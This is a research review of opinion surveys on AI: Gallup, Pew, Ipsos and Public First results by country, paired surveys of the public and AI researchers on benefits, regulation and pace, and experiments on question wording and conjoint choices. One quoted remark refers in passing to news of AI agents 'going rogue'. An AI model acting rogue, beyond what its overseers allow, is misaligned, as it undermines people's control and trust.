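Gallup asked people in China who had heard of AI whether it would mostly help or harm people in their country, and whether it would make their own daily life mostly better or worse. On both questions, 93% gave the positive answer, the highest share in any of the 37 countries. Chinese opinion was already favourable before that and had been improving. In Ipsos' surveys, the share who see more benefits than drawbacks rose nine points between 2022 and 2025. People in China are also more likely than Americans to use AI daily. Some may hesitate to criticise a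 technology their government promotes, but that alone is unlikely to explain a result as lopsided as 93%.

Gallup's survey covered emotional response, awareness, frequency of use, expected impact and trust, but not whether Chinese people want AI to develop more slowly. Someone in China who expects AI to improve daily life could be content with the pace or could want it slower, as many people in the UK seem to. The 93% figure makes strong public demand for a pause less likely, but it doesn't measure that demand directly.

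Indians appear less worried about AI than most people, but also less enthusiastic than their low level of concern might suggest. In Pew's 2025 survey, 19% were more concerned than excited. No country had more than 30% who were more excited than concerned, so at least 51% of Indians felt both equally or gave no view. Pew interviewed Indians face to face, so its results include people whom an online poll would miss. Pew again asked about feelings and daily life, so the results don't show whether Indians would accept slower development.

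In Nigeria, more than two-thirds of those Gallup asked expected AI to make daily life better. In Indonesia, where Pew interviewed people face to face, at most 30% were more excited than concerned. Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Nigeria, Indonesia and India. Just over a third of all respondents ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security (GZERO Media, 2026). AI is therefore a serious concern for many people across a group that includes poorer countries, but the combined figure could hide big differences between them. It is also weak evidence of what people want done, since some may be concerned that their country will miss out on AI.

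In some poorer countries, few people would have a view on how fast AI should develop. Only 12% of people in Malawi told Gallup that they had heard of AI, and 3% that they had ever used it. Gallup asked about AI's impact only if people had heard of it, which leaves about 120 respondents in a sample of 1,000 Malawians. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of roughly nine percentage points. These respondents are also unlikely to be typical of Malawians, since they probably have more education and better internet access.

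Ipsos relies mainly on online panels, which over-represent urban, wealthier and more educated people in countries where many people are offline. Its results therefore probably overstate enthusiasm for AI in those countries. Across 32 countries, Ipsos found that 70% of higher-income workers said AI had saved them time, compared with 54% of workers in low-income households.

When surveys disagree, as they do on Brazil, it is hard to tell whether the cause is a biased sample or a different question. Ipsos found that people in Latin America are on average more likely than Europeans to see more benefits than drawbacks in AI. Pew, which interviewed Brazilians face to face, found 48% more concerned than excited, nearly as many as in the US. Ipsos's online panel could explain the contrast if it missed poorer and rural Brazilians. But Gallup also found more optimistic than pessimistic views in Brazil,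 so the difference may come mostly from what each pollster asked.

### Why countries differ

Explanations for these differences include income, experience of using AI, and trust in governments to control it. Between February and May 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 13,696 adults in 12 mostly middle-income countries whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. The table lists the main surveys, but each row measures something different, so the percentages within a column are not comparable.

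| Survey | Sample | Question | High end | Low end | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public First for Politico, Sept 2026 | 6 countries, over 2,000 people in each | Pause AI development, or continue? | UK, 51% pause | Germany, 45% pause | To Pontiki |
| Gallup with Microsoft, published Sept 2026 | 37 countries, at least 1,000 people in each | Will AI mostly help or harm people in your country? (only those aware of AI) | China, 93% help | United States, 36% help | Crónica for China, Cave for the US |
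| Pew, spring 2025 | 25 countries, including 28,333 adults outside the US | More concerned or more excited about AI in daily life? | US and Italy, 50% more concerned | South Korea, 16% more concerned | New Space Economy |
| Pew, Feb–May 2026 | 12 countries, 13,696 adults | Do you trust your country to regulate AI effectively? | Pakistan and Bangladesh, about 80% | Chile, Colombia, Peru, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem, about 40% or less | Pew Research Center |

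Two newspapers disagree about what the American figure of 36% in Gallup's row measures. Crónica reports it as the share of Americans who expect AI to do harm, while the New York Times reports it as the share who think AI is mostly helpful. The Times' version fits better with its finding that the US was the most concerned of all the countries.

#### Income

*Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that the seven high-income Western countries in Gallup's survey dominated its ranking of concern about AI, a pattern Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". But Singapore and Israel, which are also rich, were among the most optimistic countries. In Singapore, 77% of respondents thought AI would help their country and 83% thought it would improve their own lives. Much poorer countries, including Afghanistan, Malawi, Bangladesh and Egypt, were among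 the least optimistic.

Attitudes to AI may also vary too much within the West to treat it as one group. Gallup's seven Western countries were the United States, Britain, Ireland, Canada, New Zealand, Malta and the Netherlands. English is an official or main language in all of them except the Netherlands, and the survey did not yet cover France, Germany, Italy or Spain. YouGov polled nine rich countries and found that people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States were consistently more negative about AI than people in the other five, all in Western Europe (*English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*). The survey that Social Europe describes found a similar split. In it, 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said that AI already harms society, compared with 35% of people in continental Europe.

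These countries have fairly similar incomes, so something else must explain the gap. People who read English may see more of the American argument about AI's dangers, though none of these surveys tests that. Language also doesn't explain Italy and Greece, where 50% and 47% of people were more concerned than excited in Pew's 2025 survey. And when Public First asked about a pause, Britain and Germany differed by only six points.

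#### Experience of using AI

Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute in the US, told Politico that people fear AI because they have heard frightening stories about it but haven't experienced its benefits. He pointed out that in five of the six countries surveyed, at least a third of people had rarely or never used AI, and predicted that fear would ease as people used it more.

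Gallup's data partly support him. In almost every country, the people who used AI most were the least anxious about it. In the US, 68% of daily users were worried, compared with 80% of those who used it less often and 74% of those who had never tried it. But the less frequent users were more worried than those who had never tried it, so not all use reassures people. People who dislike AI are also less likely to use it every day, which would produce a gap in worry even if use never changed anyone's mind.

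A bigger problem for Chilson's prediction is that the effect is small. If every American became a daily user and felt the way today's daily users do, 68% would still be worried. Spain was the only one of Politico's six countries where fewer than a third of people had little or no experience of AI, yet more Spaniards wanted to pause than continue.

How much people use AI explains even less of the difference in attitudes between countries. In the United States, the most worried country in Gallup's survey, 32% of people had never tried AI, compared with 57% in the median country. Daily use was also higher in the United States, at 23%, than in Vietnam, where 12% used AI daily and 91% expected it to help their country. In Singapore, 46% used AI every day and few were pessimistic about it. Even daily users can be wary. In Ireland, the Netherlands, Canada, the UK and the US, no more than half of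 them said they trusted the information AI gave them.

Governments may influence these attitudes more than personal experience does. Husan Chahal, who studies AI risk at the National Bureau of Asian Research, told the New York Times that many governments, especially in Asia, present AI mainly as a tool for economic development, though she said this doesn't mean they are unconcerned about catastrophic risks. Edward Lim, who runs a start-up accelerator's programme in Vietnam, suggested that wages there are low enough for workers to compete with AI agents, and that concern in Singapore is growing with news of agents going rogue. Both explanations are plausible, but comparing attitudes before and after a government campaign, or between occupations, would test them better.

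#### Trust in governments

Pew Research Center found in 2025 that, within countries, people who were more enthusiastic about AI were generally more likely to trust their own country to regulate it. Trusting the government to control AI may make people worry less about it, or people who think AI is harmless may trust regulators more because they expect less of them.

Low trust in regulation does not explain well why people in some countries are more worried about AI than people in others. About eight in ten people in Bangladesh trust their country to regulate AI, but Bangladesh was among the least optimistic countries in Gallup's survey. In Colombia, roughly four in ten or fewer have that trust, yet optimists outnumber pessimists. Other places fit the explanation better, such as Greece, where only 22% trusted their country to regulate AI in 2025 and concern was high. The Palestinian territories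 also combined low trust with negative feelings about AI, although war and occupation could account for both.

Trust in a regulator often depends on who is in power. In the US, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted their country to regulate AI in 2025, when a Republican was president. Among all Americans, 44% trusted it to do so and 47% did not. Some of those without that trust may think the government is too weak to control AI companies, and they might welcome a stronger regulator. Others may think it would regulate too much, and they would probably resist one.

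For most of the world, the rules that matter most are those of the countries that build advanced AI. In the 12 countries Pew surveyed in 2026, a median of 43% trusted China to regulate AI effectively, compared with 35% for the US and 34% for the European Union. In 2025, people in 25 countries tended to trust the EU most and China least. The difference is weak evidence that trust in China has grown, because the surveys covered different sets of countries and people in middle-income countries generally view China more favourably than people in rich ones do.

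People's trust in a country to regulate AI seems to reflect how much they like that country more than what they think of its AI policy. Among Peruvians with a positive view of China, 57% trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 26% of those with a negative view. Trust is also related to knowledge of AI. In Sri Lanka, 76% of people who had heard or read a lot about AI trusted the EU to regulate it, compared with 44% of those who had heard less, partly because people who know little about AI more often say they are unsure. In Malaysia and Colombia, about a quarter or more of adults were unsure whether to trust even their own country to regulate AI.

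## Surveys that ask publics and AI researchers the same questions

The polls described so far covered only the public, so they can't show that the public is more cautious about AI than experts are. If 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast, perhaps 64% of AI researchers do too. A fair comparison requires asking both groups the same question with the same answer options.

At least three studies asked the public and AI researchers the same questions in 2023 and 2024. Pew Research Center (2025) ran the largest, which covers AI in general. Another covers only AI systems that might have experiences of their own. Only the smallest asked about the pace of development.

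### How Pew found its experts

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* reports surveys of 5,410 American adults from Pew's probability panel, conducted in August 2024, and 1,013 AI experts, conducted between August and October. No list of AI experts exists, so Pew built one from authors and speakers at 21 conferences, which the report's methodology names. They include NeurIPS and AAAI, where computer scientists present new research, trade events such as the AI Summit New York, and meetings about ethics, fairness and government. An "expert" in this survey may therefore build AI systems, sell them or study the harm they do.

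The researchers identified 8,377 people living in the US and found email addresses for 7,933 of them. A trial in August produced very few replies, so they waited for the academic year to begin, rewrote the invitations and added a $25 gift card for completing the survey. In the end, 12% of the people on the list took part.

The experts' response rate was low, but the public's was lower. If we count everyone who declined to join Pew's panel or later dropped out, only 3% of the adults Pew originally approached answered this survey. But Pew could weight the public sample to match the population. It left the experts' answers unweighted because nobody has the statistics needed to do the same for AI experts. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* about the study, the researcher Brian Kennedy says the answers represent only the experts who responded. The published margin of error for the experts, ±3.1 points,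 doesn't account for the possibility that enthusiasts were more likely to reply.

About two-thirds of the experts Pew surveyed worked at a college or university, 21% worked for a private company, and 40% were students. A different balance of sectors would not change the main finding. Among company experts, 63% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 55% of university experts. If each sector made up half the sample, the result would be 59%, close to the 56% Pew reports for all experts.

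### Far apart on benefits, close together on regulation

The table gives Pew's main results, from the report by McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) and its chapter *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*. The last column is the experts' share minus the public's.

| Answer | US adults | AI experts | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% | +39 |
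| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% | +36 |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | 24% | 76% | +52 |
| Positive effect on how people do their jobs | 23% | 73% | +50 |
| Positive effect on medical care | 44% | 84% | +40 |
| Positive effect on elections | 9% | 11% | +2 |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs in the US | 64% | 39% | −25 |
| Extremely or very concerned about job loss | 56% | 25% | −31 |
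| Extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% | +4 |
| Extremely or very concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| Government will not go far enough in regulating AI | 58% | 56% | −2 |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI effectively | 62% | 53% | −9 |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% | −4 |

The public's greater uncertainty doesn't explain why it is less hopeful than experts. Pew found that 17% of adults and 56% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, while 16% of adults and 6% of experts were not sure. Excluding those who were not sure raises the positive shares to 20% and 60%, but the gap stays at about 39 points.

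Experts were more pessimistic than the public on some questions. More of them expected AI to harm elections (61% against 50%), and slightly more expected it to worsen the news people get (56% against 51%). They were also nearly twice as likely to think AI would reduce the number of truck-driving jobs (62% against 33%), though fewer of them expected job losses overall.

On regulation, 58% of adults and 56% of experts were more worried that the government would do too little than that it would do too much, a difference that is not statistically significant. The report's text gives the share who were unsure as 16% of adults and 21% of experts, but its full results give 21% for adults, so the text has probably swapped the two groups. If so, about 28% of experts feared too much regulation, compared with 21% of the public. If the text is right about the experts, their figure is about 23%. Either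 way, experts who feared too little regulation outnumbered those who feared too much by at least about two to one.

Both groups find current rules too weak, but they may still disagree about which rules to add. Someone who answers "not far enough" might want labels on AI-generated pictures, or might want every large model to be licensed. A nonprofit worker whom Pew interviewed wanted only limited regulation so that the US could compete, but added that "for us not to have guardrails around [AI], to me, is wild". That person would have given the same majority answer as someone who supports a pause.

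Pew's Eileen Yam told 80,000 Hours that experts and the public also agree in not having much faith in the institutions that might regulate AI, whether companies or the government.

Among the experts, 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those who worked for companies. The overall share was 55%, but it would have been just under 50% if academics and company staff had each made up half of the sample, so we can't be sure that most AI experts distrust companies. The two groups were fairly close in their confidence in government, with 56% of university experts and 48% of company experts lacking it.

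The views of company experts in this survey are also a poor guide to those of the developers of the most advanced AI, because many people who speak at conferences on AI in finance or health care work for firms that use AI but do not build large models. Letters and petitions show that some staff at the leading developers want more caution, but they don't show how many.

Pew's results are now two years old. The share of the public that is more concerned than excited about AI has barely changed, from 51% in August 2024 to 52% in June 2026. Experts' views may have changed more, given how much the technology has changed since 2024.

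### AI that might have experiences of its own

Researchers and the public were further apart on regulation in a survey about a much narrower subject, AI with "subjective experience". *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports the responses of 825 American adults and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, collected in May 2024, a few months before Pew's survey. By its definition, a system has subjective experience if it perceives the world from its own point of view and can have feelings such as pleasure and pain.

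Among the public, 66% agreed that governments should regulate such systems now. Researchers were split, with 41% agreeing and 40% disagreeing. The public was also less opposed to government bans, which 41% of the public and 66% of researchers rejected. Still, only 31% of the public favored a ban.

The public was more willing to ask developers to hold back than to support a government ban. In the survey, 41% of the public agreed that developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience and 31% disagreed, compared with 17% and 59% of researchers. For a government ban, the public figures were exactly reversed, with 31% agreeing and 41% disagreeing, which may be a coincidence or an error in the paper. If the figures are right, some people want companies to refrain from building such systems but don't want the state to forbid it.

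Most researchers were open to regulation in principle, with 78% rejecting the idea that governments should never regulate AI with subjective experience, compared with 70% of the public. Most also agreed that developers should start putting safeguards in place now (68%, compared with 85% of the public). The main disagreement seems to be about timing. The median estimate of the chance that such systems already existed was 1% among researchers and 5% among the public. Someone who thinks these systems almost certainly don't exist yet can reasonably believe that governments should regulate them eventually but needn't do so now.

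This probably explains most of the contrast with Pew, which asked about the use of AI that Americans already encounter and got nearly the same answer from experts and the public. When the question was about AI with subjective experience, the gap between researchers and the public in support for regulation was 25 points. The 41% figure does not measure researchers' support for regulating AI in general.

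Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, may also have widened the gap, because these were agree-disagree items. It can't be the whole explanation, because most of the public rejected the statement that governments should never regulate. Each person saw only seven of the fourteen statements on governance and risk, so sampling error is somewhat larger than if everyone had rated them all. About 410 adults and 290 researchers would have rated each statement, which gives margins of roughly five and six points for random samples. The gaps of around 25 points are much larger.

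It is also unclear whether people who supported safeguards wanted to prevent AI systems from suffering or to protect humans from them. Among the public, 59% agreed that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, compared with 46% of researchers.

### The pace of development

Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) provide the best direct comparison of views on pace in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*. In October 2023 they asked 396 registered US voters and 118 machine-learning researchers from around the world whether to pause, slow down, maintain or accelerate the development of advanced AI. Voters were more likely than researchers to choose slowing or pausing. The chi-squared statistic for the difference was 56, compared with about 3 expected if the two groups held the same views, so the difference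 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The greater worry is that the respondents may not be representative. The team emailed 8,000 people who had published at one of the top three machine-learning conferences and offered them $50 for a ten-minute survey, but only about 1.5% completed it. The team acknowledges that people who were especially concerned or especially unconcerned about AI may have been more likely to take part. The gap between voters and typical researchers would be wider than the study found if concerned researchers were overrepresented, and narrower if unconcerned ones were. The voters came from an opt-in panel, and their answers needed heavy weighting, with a design effect of 2.8. The 396 voters are therefore about as informative as a random sample of 140, which has a margin of error of about eight points.

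The questionnaire may have made respondents more cautious. Before the question on pace, they rated the likelihood and impact of 18 possible harms, including terrorist attacks with biological weapons, the collapse of civilization and human extinction. They then read "what should we do about risks from advanced AI?" and chose a speed. There was no similar list of benefits. Both groups rated the same harms, but researchers had probably met these scenarios before, and voters may have found them newer and more alarming. If so, the gap the survey found is somewhat larger than the real one.

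Still, the direction fits the rest of the results, in which voters rated the harms as both more likely and more damaging than researchers did. The two groups broadly agreed on how the risks compare, and both saw catastrophes such as civilizational collapse as less likely than economic harms but worse if they happened.

Voters who want slower development don't necessarily want their own government in charge of it. Majorities of both voters and researchers thought that international treaties and organizations should manage the risks of advanced AI. Voters were more cautious than researchers about speed, but they were also more willing to leave the risks to technology companies (about 26% of voters chose them, compared with 15% of researchers) and less willing to leave them to national governments. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues,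 2025) cites the study as showing that both groups favor AI regulation. The study doesn't fully support that claim, because respondents were asked who should manage the risks, on the assumption that someone should. Pew's question is better evidence of views on regulation.

Larger surveys of researchers exist, but they have no matching survey of the public. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, AI Impacts asked researchers in 2023 whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, and they disagreed. Hatz and colleagues describe the survey as the largest and most recent of its kind when they wrote, and note that researchers gave a real chance to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. The public therefore differed from a divided group of researchers who had no consensus for going faster. But the survey is now dated, and its question about what is best for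 humanity differs from a pollster's question about whether AI is moving too fast.

Across the three paired studies, the gap between the public and experts was about 39 points on whether AI will benefit the country, about 25 points on whether to regulate or forgo AI with subjective experience, and close to zero on whether American regulation is too weak. This suggests that many experts would accept safety standards but reject a ban. American voters also chose safety standards over a ban when the AI Policy Institute offered them both, so the two groups may differ less on policy than in how they feel about AI.

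None of the three studies asked both groups whether AI is developing too fast, whether companies should have to prove that a model is safe before releasing it, whether to prohibit superhuman AI, or whether they preferred standards or a ban. None of them treated the leaders or staff of the top developers as a separate group, either. The Bryson Gillette survey, which included some people who work in AI, is only a partial substitute.

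### Why experts are more hopeful

Some of the gap between experts and the public exists because AI experts are mostly men. Men made up 74% of Pew's experts, and they were more optimistic about AI than women were, both among experts and among the public. Among experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. If half the experts had been women, the overall share would have been about 50% instead of 56%, narrowing the 39-point gap by about 6 points.

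Other traits matter too. Half the experts were Asian, and 31% of Asian adults in Pew's public sample expected a positive effect. That was the highest share in any group by gender, age or race, but still 25 points below the experts. Young Asian men with postgraduate degrees may be more hopeful than any of these groups alone, so demographics could explain more of the gap than the published tables show. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because female experts were three times as likely to be hopeful as women in general (36% against 12%).

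Lack of understanding doesn't seem to fully explain why the public fears AI more than experts do, since experts were at least as worried as the public about inaccurate information and biased decisions, and more pessimistic about elections. Experts' knowledge may even have raised their concern in some cases. For example, 51% of experts and 19% of the public thought that AI would drive better than professional drivers, which is probably a large part of why experts foresaw fewer jobs for truck drivers.

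In the survey on subjective experience, researchers and the public made similar forecasts of when AI with subjective experience would arrive, with no statistically significant difference between their medians. They still disagreed about regulating it, so disagreement about timing can't be the main cause, though disagreement about how dangerous such systems would be might contribute.

Hatz and colleagues found something similar among American local officials. Those with more education were more optimistic about AI's effect on innovation, but also more concerned about surveillance and more supportive of strict privacy rules. We would not expect this if learning simply made people less cautious, although education isn't the same as knowledge of AI.

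Knowing how AI works also doesn't make someone an authority on its effects. Among Pew's experts, 69% thought AI would be good for the economy, compared with 21% of the public. Experience of training language models is a weak basis for forecasting wages or employment, so although the experts' answers deserve more weight on what AI systems can do, it isn't obvious that they deserve much more on the economy.

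Selection into the field is probably an important reason AI experts are more optimistic than the public, since people who expect a technology to do good are more likely to spend their careers on it. Pew's figures by age fit this explanation slightly better than the idea that working in AI gradually makes people optimistic. Among experts, 57% of those under 30 expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 54% of those 45 and over. If years in the field steadily increased optimism, we might expect older experts to be more optimistic. This is weak evidence, because age is only a rough measure of experience and disappointed people may have left the field. A stronger test would survey students before they choose AI and again several years later.

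Money may also contribute to the gap. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that researchers could have an incentive to play down risks they may be causing, but say they can't tell from their data whether researchers are too calm or voters too alarmed. Pew's survey gives a rough idea of how much working for a company could matter. Company experts were 8 points more likely than university experts to expect AI to be good for the country. But 55% of university experts expected this, 38 points more than the public, so working for a company can explain only a small part of the gap.

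The sectors differ much more, by 21 points, on whether companies can be trusted. We would expect this if people defend their employers, though company staff may also have seen good practices that academics haven't. Academics have financial interests too. Many depend on research funding that grows with enthusiasm for AI, and many of the students in Pew's sample will presumably look for jobs in the industry. Comparing universities with companies doesn't show the effect of any interest they share.

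Experts may also expect to benefit more from AI. About three-quarters of them thought it was more likely to benefit than harm them personally, compared with about a quarter of the public. They were also less than half as likely as the public to be very worried about job loss. Both groups could be right about their own prospects. If people judge what is good for the country partly by what is good for them, experts would be more hopeful even if they were honest and knew no more than anyone else.

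## Experiments on wording, costs and arguments

Comparing the public with experts makes sense only if the public's answers express views that people really hold. Sceptics think most people have no settled opinion on AI policy and agree with whatever sounds prudent. Fathom's *AI Governance*, which describes an American survey, makes the milder complaint that polls tend to find "easy agreement" on aims such as child safety without asking what people would give up to achieve them.

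Acquiescence can produce a majority for a statement that most people don't actually support. Some people agree with any statement out of politeness, and others because agreeing takes less effort than thinking of an objection. This predictably inflates agreement, so a poll would overstate support for "AI development should slow down" and also for "AI development should speed up".

*Non-attitudes* are answers that people make up on the spot because a pollster has asked. The political scientist Philip Converse popularised the idea in 1964, after noticing that people interviewed several times often changed their answers about policy as if at random. Made-up answers don't necessarily favour caution. Random answers pull the result towards an even split, which would hide a majority. Made-up answers can create a majority only if something in the question, such as a one-sided introduction, pushes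 most of them the same way.

Reversing a statement shows whether people tend to agree regardless of what it says (acquiescence). To detect non-attitudes, or answers given without a real opinion, researchers can check whether answers stay the same when an irrelevant detail changes, or whether they change when a relevant one does.

### A statement and its opposite

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) uses data from the Sentience Institute's AIMS survey. In mid-2023, 1,099 American adults rated how much they agreed with "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and with the same statement beginning with "I oppose" instead. The scale ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so 4 is neutral.

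The average was 4.90 for the "support" version and 3.40 for the "oppose" version. People on the whole agreed with the first and disagreed with the second, as they would if they had a real preference for slowing down. If they simply agreed with everything, both averages would be well above 4.

The two averages also give a rough estimate of how much acquiescence there was. Suppose that each average starts at 4, that people's real leaning raises one and lowers the other by the same amount, and that the pull towards agreeing raises both. Then:

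- 4.90 = 4 + leaning + pull
- 3.40 = 4 − leaning + pull

Subtracting one line from the other gives a leaning of 0.75, and adding them gives a pull of 0.15. On these assumptions, acquiescence explains about a sixth of the distance between 4.90 and neutral. Even a sixth may be too high, because "I oppose regulation that slows down" is a confusing sentence. People who wanted slower development but misread it would have raised the 3.40, just as acquiescence would.

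The leaning is real but mild, less than one step on a seven-point scale. The survey also focused on AI's risks, which Bullock and colleagues acknowledge may have influenced people's answers.

The survey had no reversed statements about bans. The average was 4.66 for banning artificial general intelligence smarter than humans, 4.64 for a global ban on data centres large enough to train such systems, and 4.82 for a global ban on developing sentience in AI. If acquiescence was as strong here as for slowing down, all three would still be above neutral after the correction, but nobody can check this from the data. Bans also scored almost as high as much weaker measures, which is suspicious, though people rated each one separately.

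The answers are more consistent than we would expect if people had made them up. Those who trusted chatbots, language models and other AI systems were less likely to support slowing AI down (a correlation of −0.46) or banning it (−0.38). Acquiescence would weaken this pattern, because someone who agrees with every statement would say they trust AI and also want it banned. People who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support both kinds of measure, but that is weaker evidence because the statements about risk and bans were all worded so that agreeing meant caution.

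### Changing the label

In a GovAI (2019) survey of 2,000 Americans, the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe randomly varied whether a statement about the need for careful management referred to "AI", "AI and robots" or "robots". According to GovAI's *Appendix C*, the label made no detectable difference to how strongly people agreed. The average was 1.49 for AI, 1.46 for AI and robots and 1.40 for robots, on a scale that seems to run from −2 to 2. If the label had no effect, chance would produce differences at least this large about 15% of the time (p = 0.146).

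The experiment shows that support for careful management doesn't depend on the word "AI" or on the image of a robot. It can't show whether people agreed out of conviction or out of a habit of agreeing with anything prudent, since either would produce agreement under all three labels. With 82% of Americans agreeing and 6% disagreeing, there was also little room for a label to change the result.

Other parts of the survey show that respondents knew the terms differ, because the term they saw affected whether they said that technologies such as Google Translate or industrial robots used it. They were also less keen on developing "high-level machine intelligence" than on developing AI in general, by 0.24 points on a five-point scale, which is sensible because the difference between the two matters.

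Respondents did worse on a question about jobs. The survey asked whether automation and AI would create or destroy more jobs, and randomly set the date at 10, 20 or 50 years ahead or gave no date. The answers were about the same for every date, and about a quarter of people said they didn't know. Some may believe that the effect on jobs won't grow with time. It seems at least as likely that many answers were non-attitudes, from people who had never thought about the question and gave a general impression of AI whatever the date.

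Asking people for their reasons is another check. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* follows up a poll that asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In that poll, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. Among those who disagreed, 36% said other priorities were more important, often naming climate change. They objected to the risk's ranking, and some of them may well take the risk seriously. But people can invent reasons as easily as opinions, so this check is weaker than an experiment.

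### Choosing between packages

A conjoint experiment avoids acquiescence because respondents must choose between two policy packages shown side by side. The researchers vary the features of each package at random.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people from opt-in panels in seven countries. Each person judged nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either innovation or people's safety against AI harms. It was written by either governments or technology firms and applied either nationally or internationally.

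Such choices show the effect of one feature. For example, 1,000 pairs might contain 1,000 safety proposals and 1,000 innovation proposals.

- In 570 pairs, one proposal is for safety and the other for innovation. People choose safety in 345 of these pairs and innovation in 225.
- In 215 pairs, both proposals are for safety. People have to choose one from each pair, so they choose 215 safety proposals.
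- In 215 pairs, both are for innovation, so they choose 215 innovation proposals.

People choose 560 of the 1,000 safety proposals and 440 of the 1,000 innovation proposals. The effect of safety is 56% minus 44%, or 12 percentage points. The proposals also differ in who writes the rules and where they apply. Randomisation spreads those features evenly across safety and innovation proposals, so they can't explain the gap.

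The example's numbers are invented to match the study, which found an effect of about 12 points and in which the two proposals had the same aim about 43% of the time. They imply that when people had to pick between safety and innovation, about 61% picked safety (345/570). That is a clear majority, but well below the 80% of American voters who chose "careful development" over "rapid advancement" in the Fox News poll.

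People cared much less about who regulates AI and at what level, preferring governments to firms and international to national rules by about 3 points each. By the same arithmetic, each preference is roughly 53% to 47% in a direct choice. The table gives the results by country. Its second column is from a separate question that asked people how much they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that AI requires regulation.

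| Country | AI requires regulation | Safety over innovation | Who should write the rules | Where they should apply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK | 5.54 | Strong | Governments | Internationally |
| Germany | 5.30 | Strong | Governments | Internationally |
| US | 5.40 | Strong | Governments | No clear preference |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Weaker | Firms, slightly | Internationally |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Weaker | No clear preference | Internationally |
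| India | 4.77 | Modest | No clear preference | Internationally |
| China | 5.59 | Not statistically significant | Governments | Nationally |

Agree-disagree questions can mislead. Chinese respondents, for example, agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation, but had the weakest preference for safety when they had to choose. They also gave every proposal higher ratings than people elsewhere did, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute to a different style of answering. For the same reason, above-neutral ratings for even the less popular proposals don't mean much.

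Many people in the study answered carelessly. An attention check required them to ignore the question's apparent subject and tick only "Radio" and "TikTok", and 39% failed. In the conjoint, people chose whichever proposal came first 55.8% of the time. Order shouldn't matter, yet it gave the first proposal an advantage of almost 12 points, compared with about 21 points for safety in a direct choice. Safety proposals came first as often as innovation proposals did, so this can't have created the preference for safety. That preference was slightly stronger among people who passed the attention check, so carelessness seems to have made the public appear less cautious here.

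The preference for government rules seems less firm. It was 3 to 4 points stronger in the later rounds of choices than in the first, even though the three subjects came in random order. Since it averaged only about 3 points, people can hardly have preferred governments at the start. The preference for safety barely changed with the order. People seem to have come to the survey with a view about what AI rules should achieve, and to have decided who should make them while answering.

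In an exploratory comparison, people with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs also favoured safety, but less strongly than everyone else. This supports the idea of a gap between elite and popular opinion, although the comparison covered elites in general, very few of whom can have worked for AI developers.

### Strictness and cost

Lundgren and Tallberg didn't vary how strict the rules would be or what people would have to give up for them. "Strengthening innovation" was a rival aim, but they didn't tell respondents that safety would mean slower growth, later cures or a pause. Respondents also couldn't reject regulation altogether. The result is about what regulation should be for, and people who want very little of it could have answered in the same way as people who want a lot.

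Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, came closer to testing strictness. In mid-2024 they asked 45,135 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, India and China to choose between international agreements on AI. The agreements varied in how many countries took part, who led the drafting, what they covered, and whether enforcement was global, multilateral, domestic or absent. Broad participation had the strongest effect on people's choices, people in all six countries preferred the United Nations to lead, and some of the enforcement mechanisms had strong support. The support for enforcement suggests that people didn't just like the sound of an agreement.

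When Gallego and colleagues asked people about their worries, autonomous weapons and lost jobs came up most, yet agreements on user data got the most support in the conjoint experiment. The researchers say the reason is unclear, but suggest that people may think rules work better for data. Some respondents may also have improvised by picking the subject that sounded most familiar as something to regulate. This experiment had no cost feature either.

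Economic consequences probably matter. *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology* (Ehret, 2022) used a comparative conjoint experiment designed to test whether they affect demands to restrict or even prohibit AI. Lundgren and Tallberg cite it as evidence that people's attitudes to regulation depend on the consequences they expect, and that economic considerations weigh more in some countries. If so, the lack of a stated cost is a serious gap, because support for a pause might vary greatly with how much it would cost.

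### Warnings, China, medicine and jobs

Experiments on arguments are simpler. Researchers show a message to a random part of the sample and compare its answers with those of people who didn't see it. *Preferences over AI Regulation*, a 2025 conference paper, divides the arguments into those about the risks of AI, the costs of regulating it, and the alternatives to government action. Researchers have tested arguments about the risks more than arguments about the costs.

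#### Expert warnings

In YouGov's poll of 3 April 2023, 69% supported a six-month pause. To test how much the technology leaders' warning had added to that support, YouGov split the respondents to its follow-up poll into three groups. Support was 58% among those given no argument, 61% among those given the warning, and 60% among those given the warning and an opposing statement.

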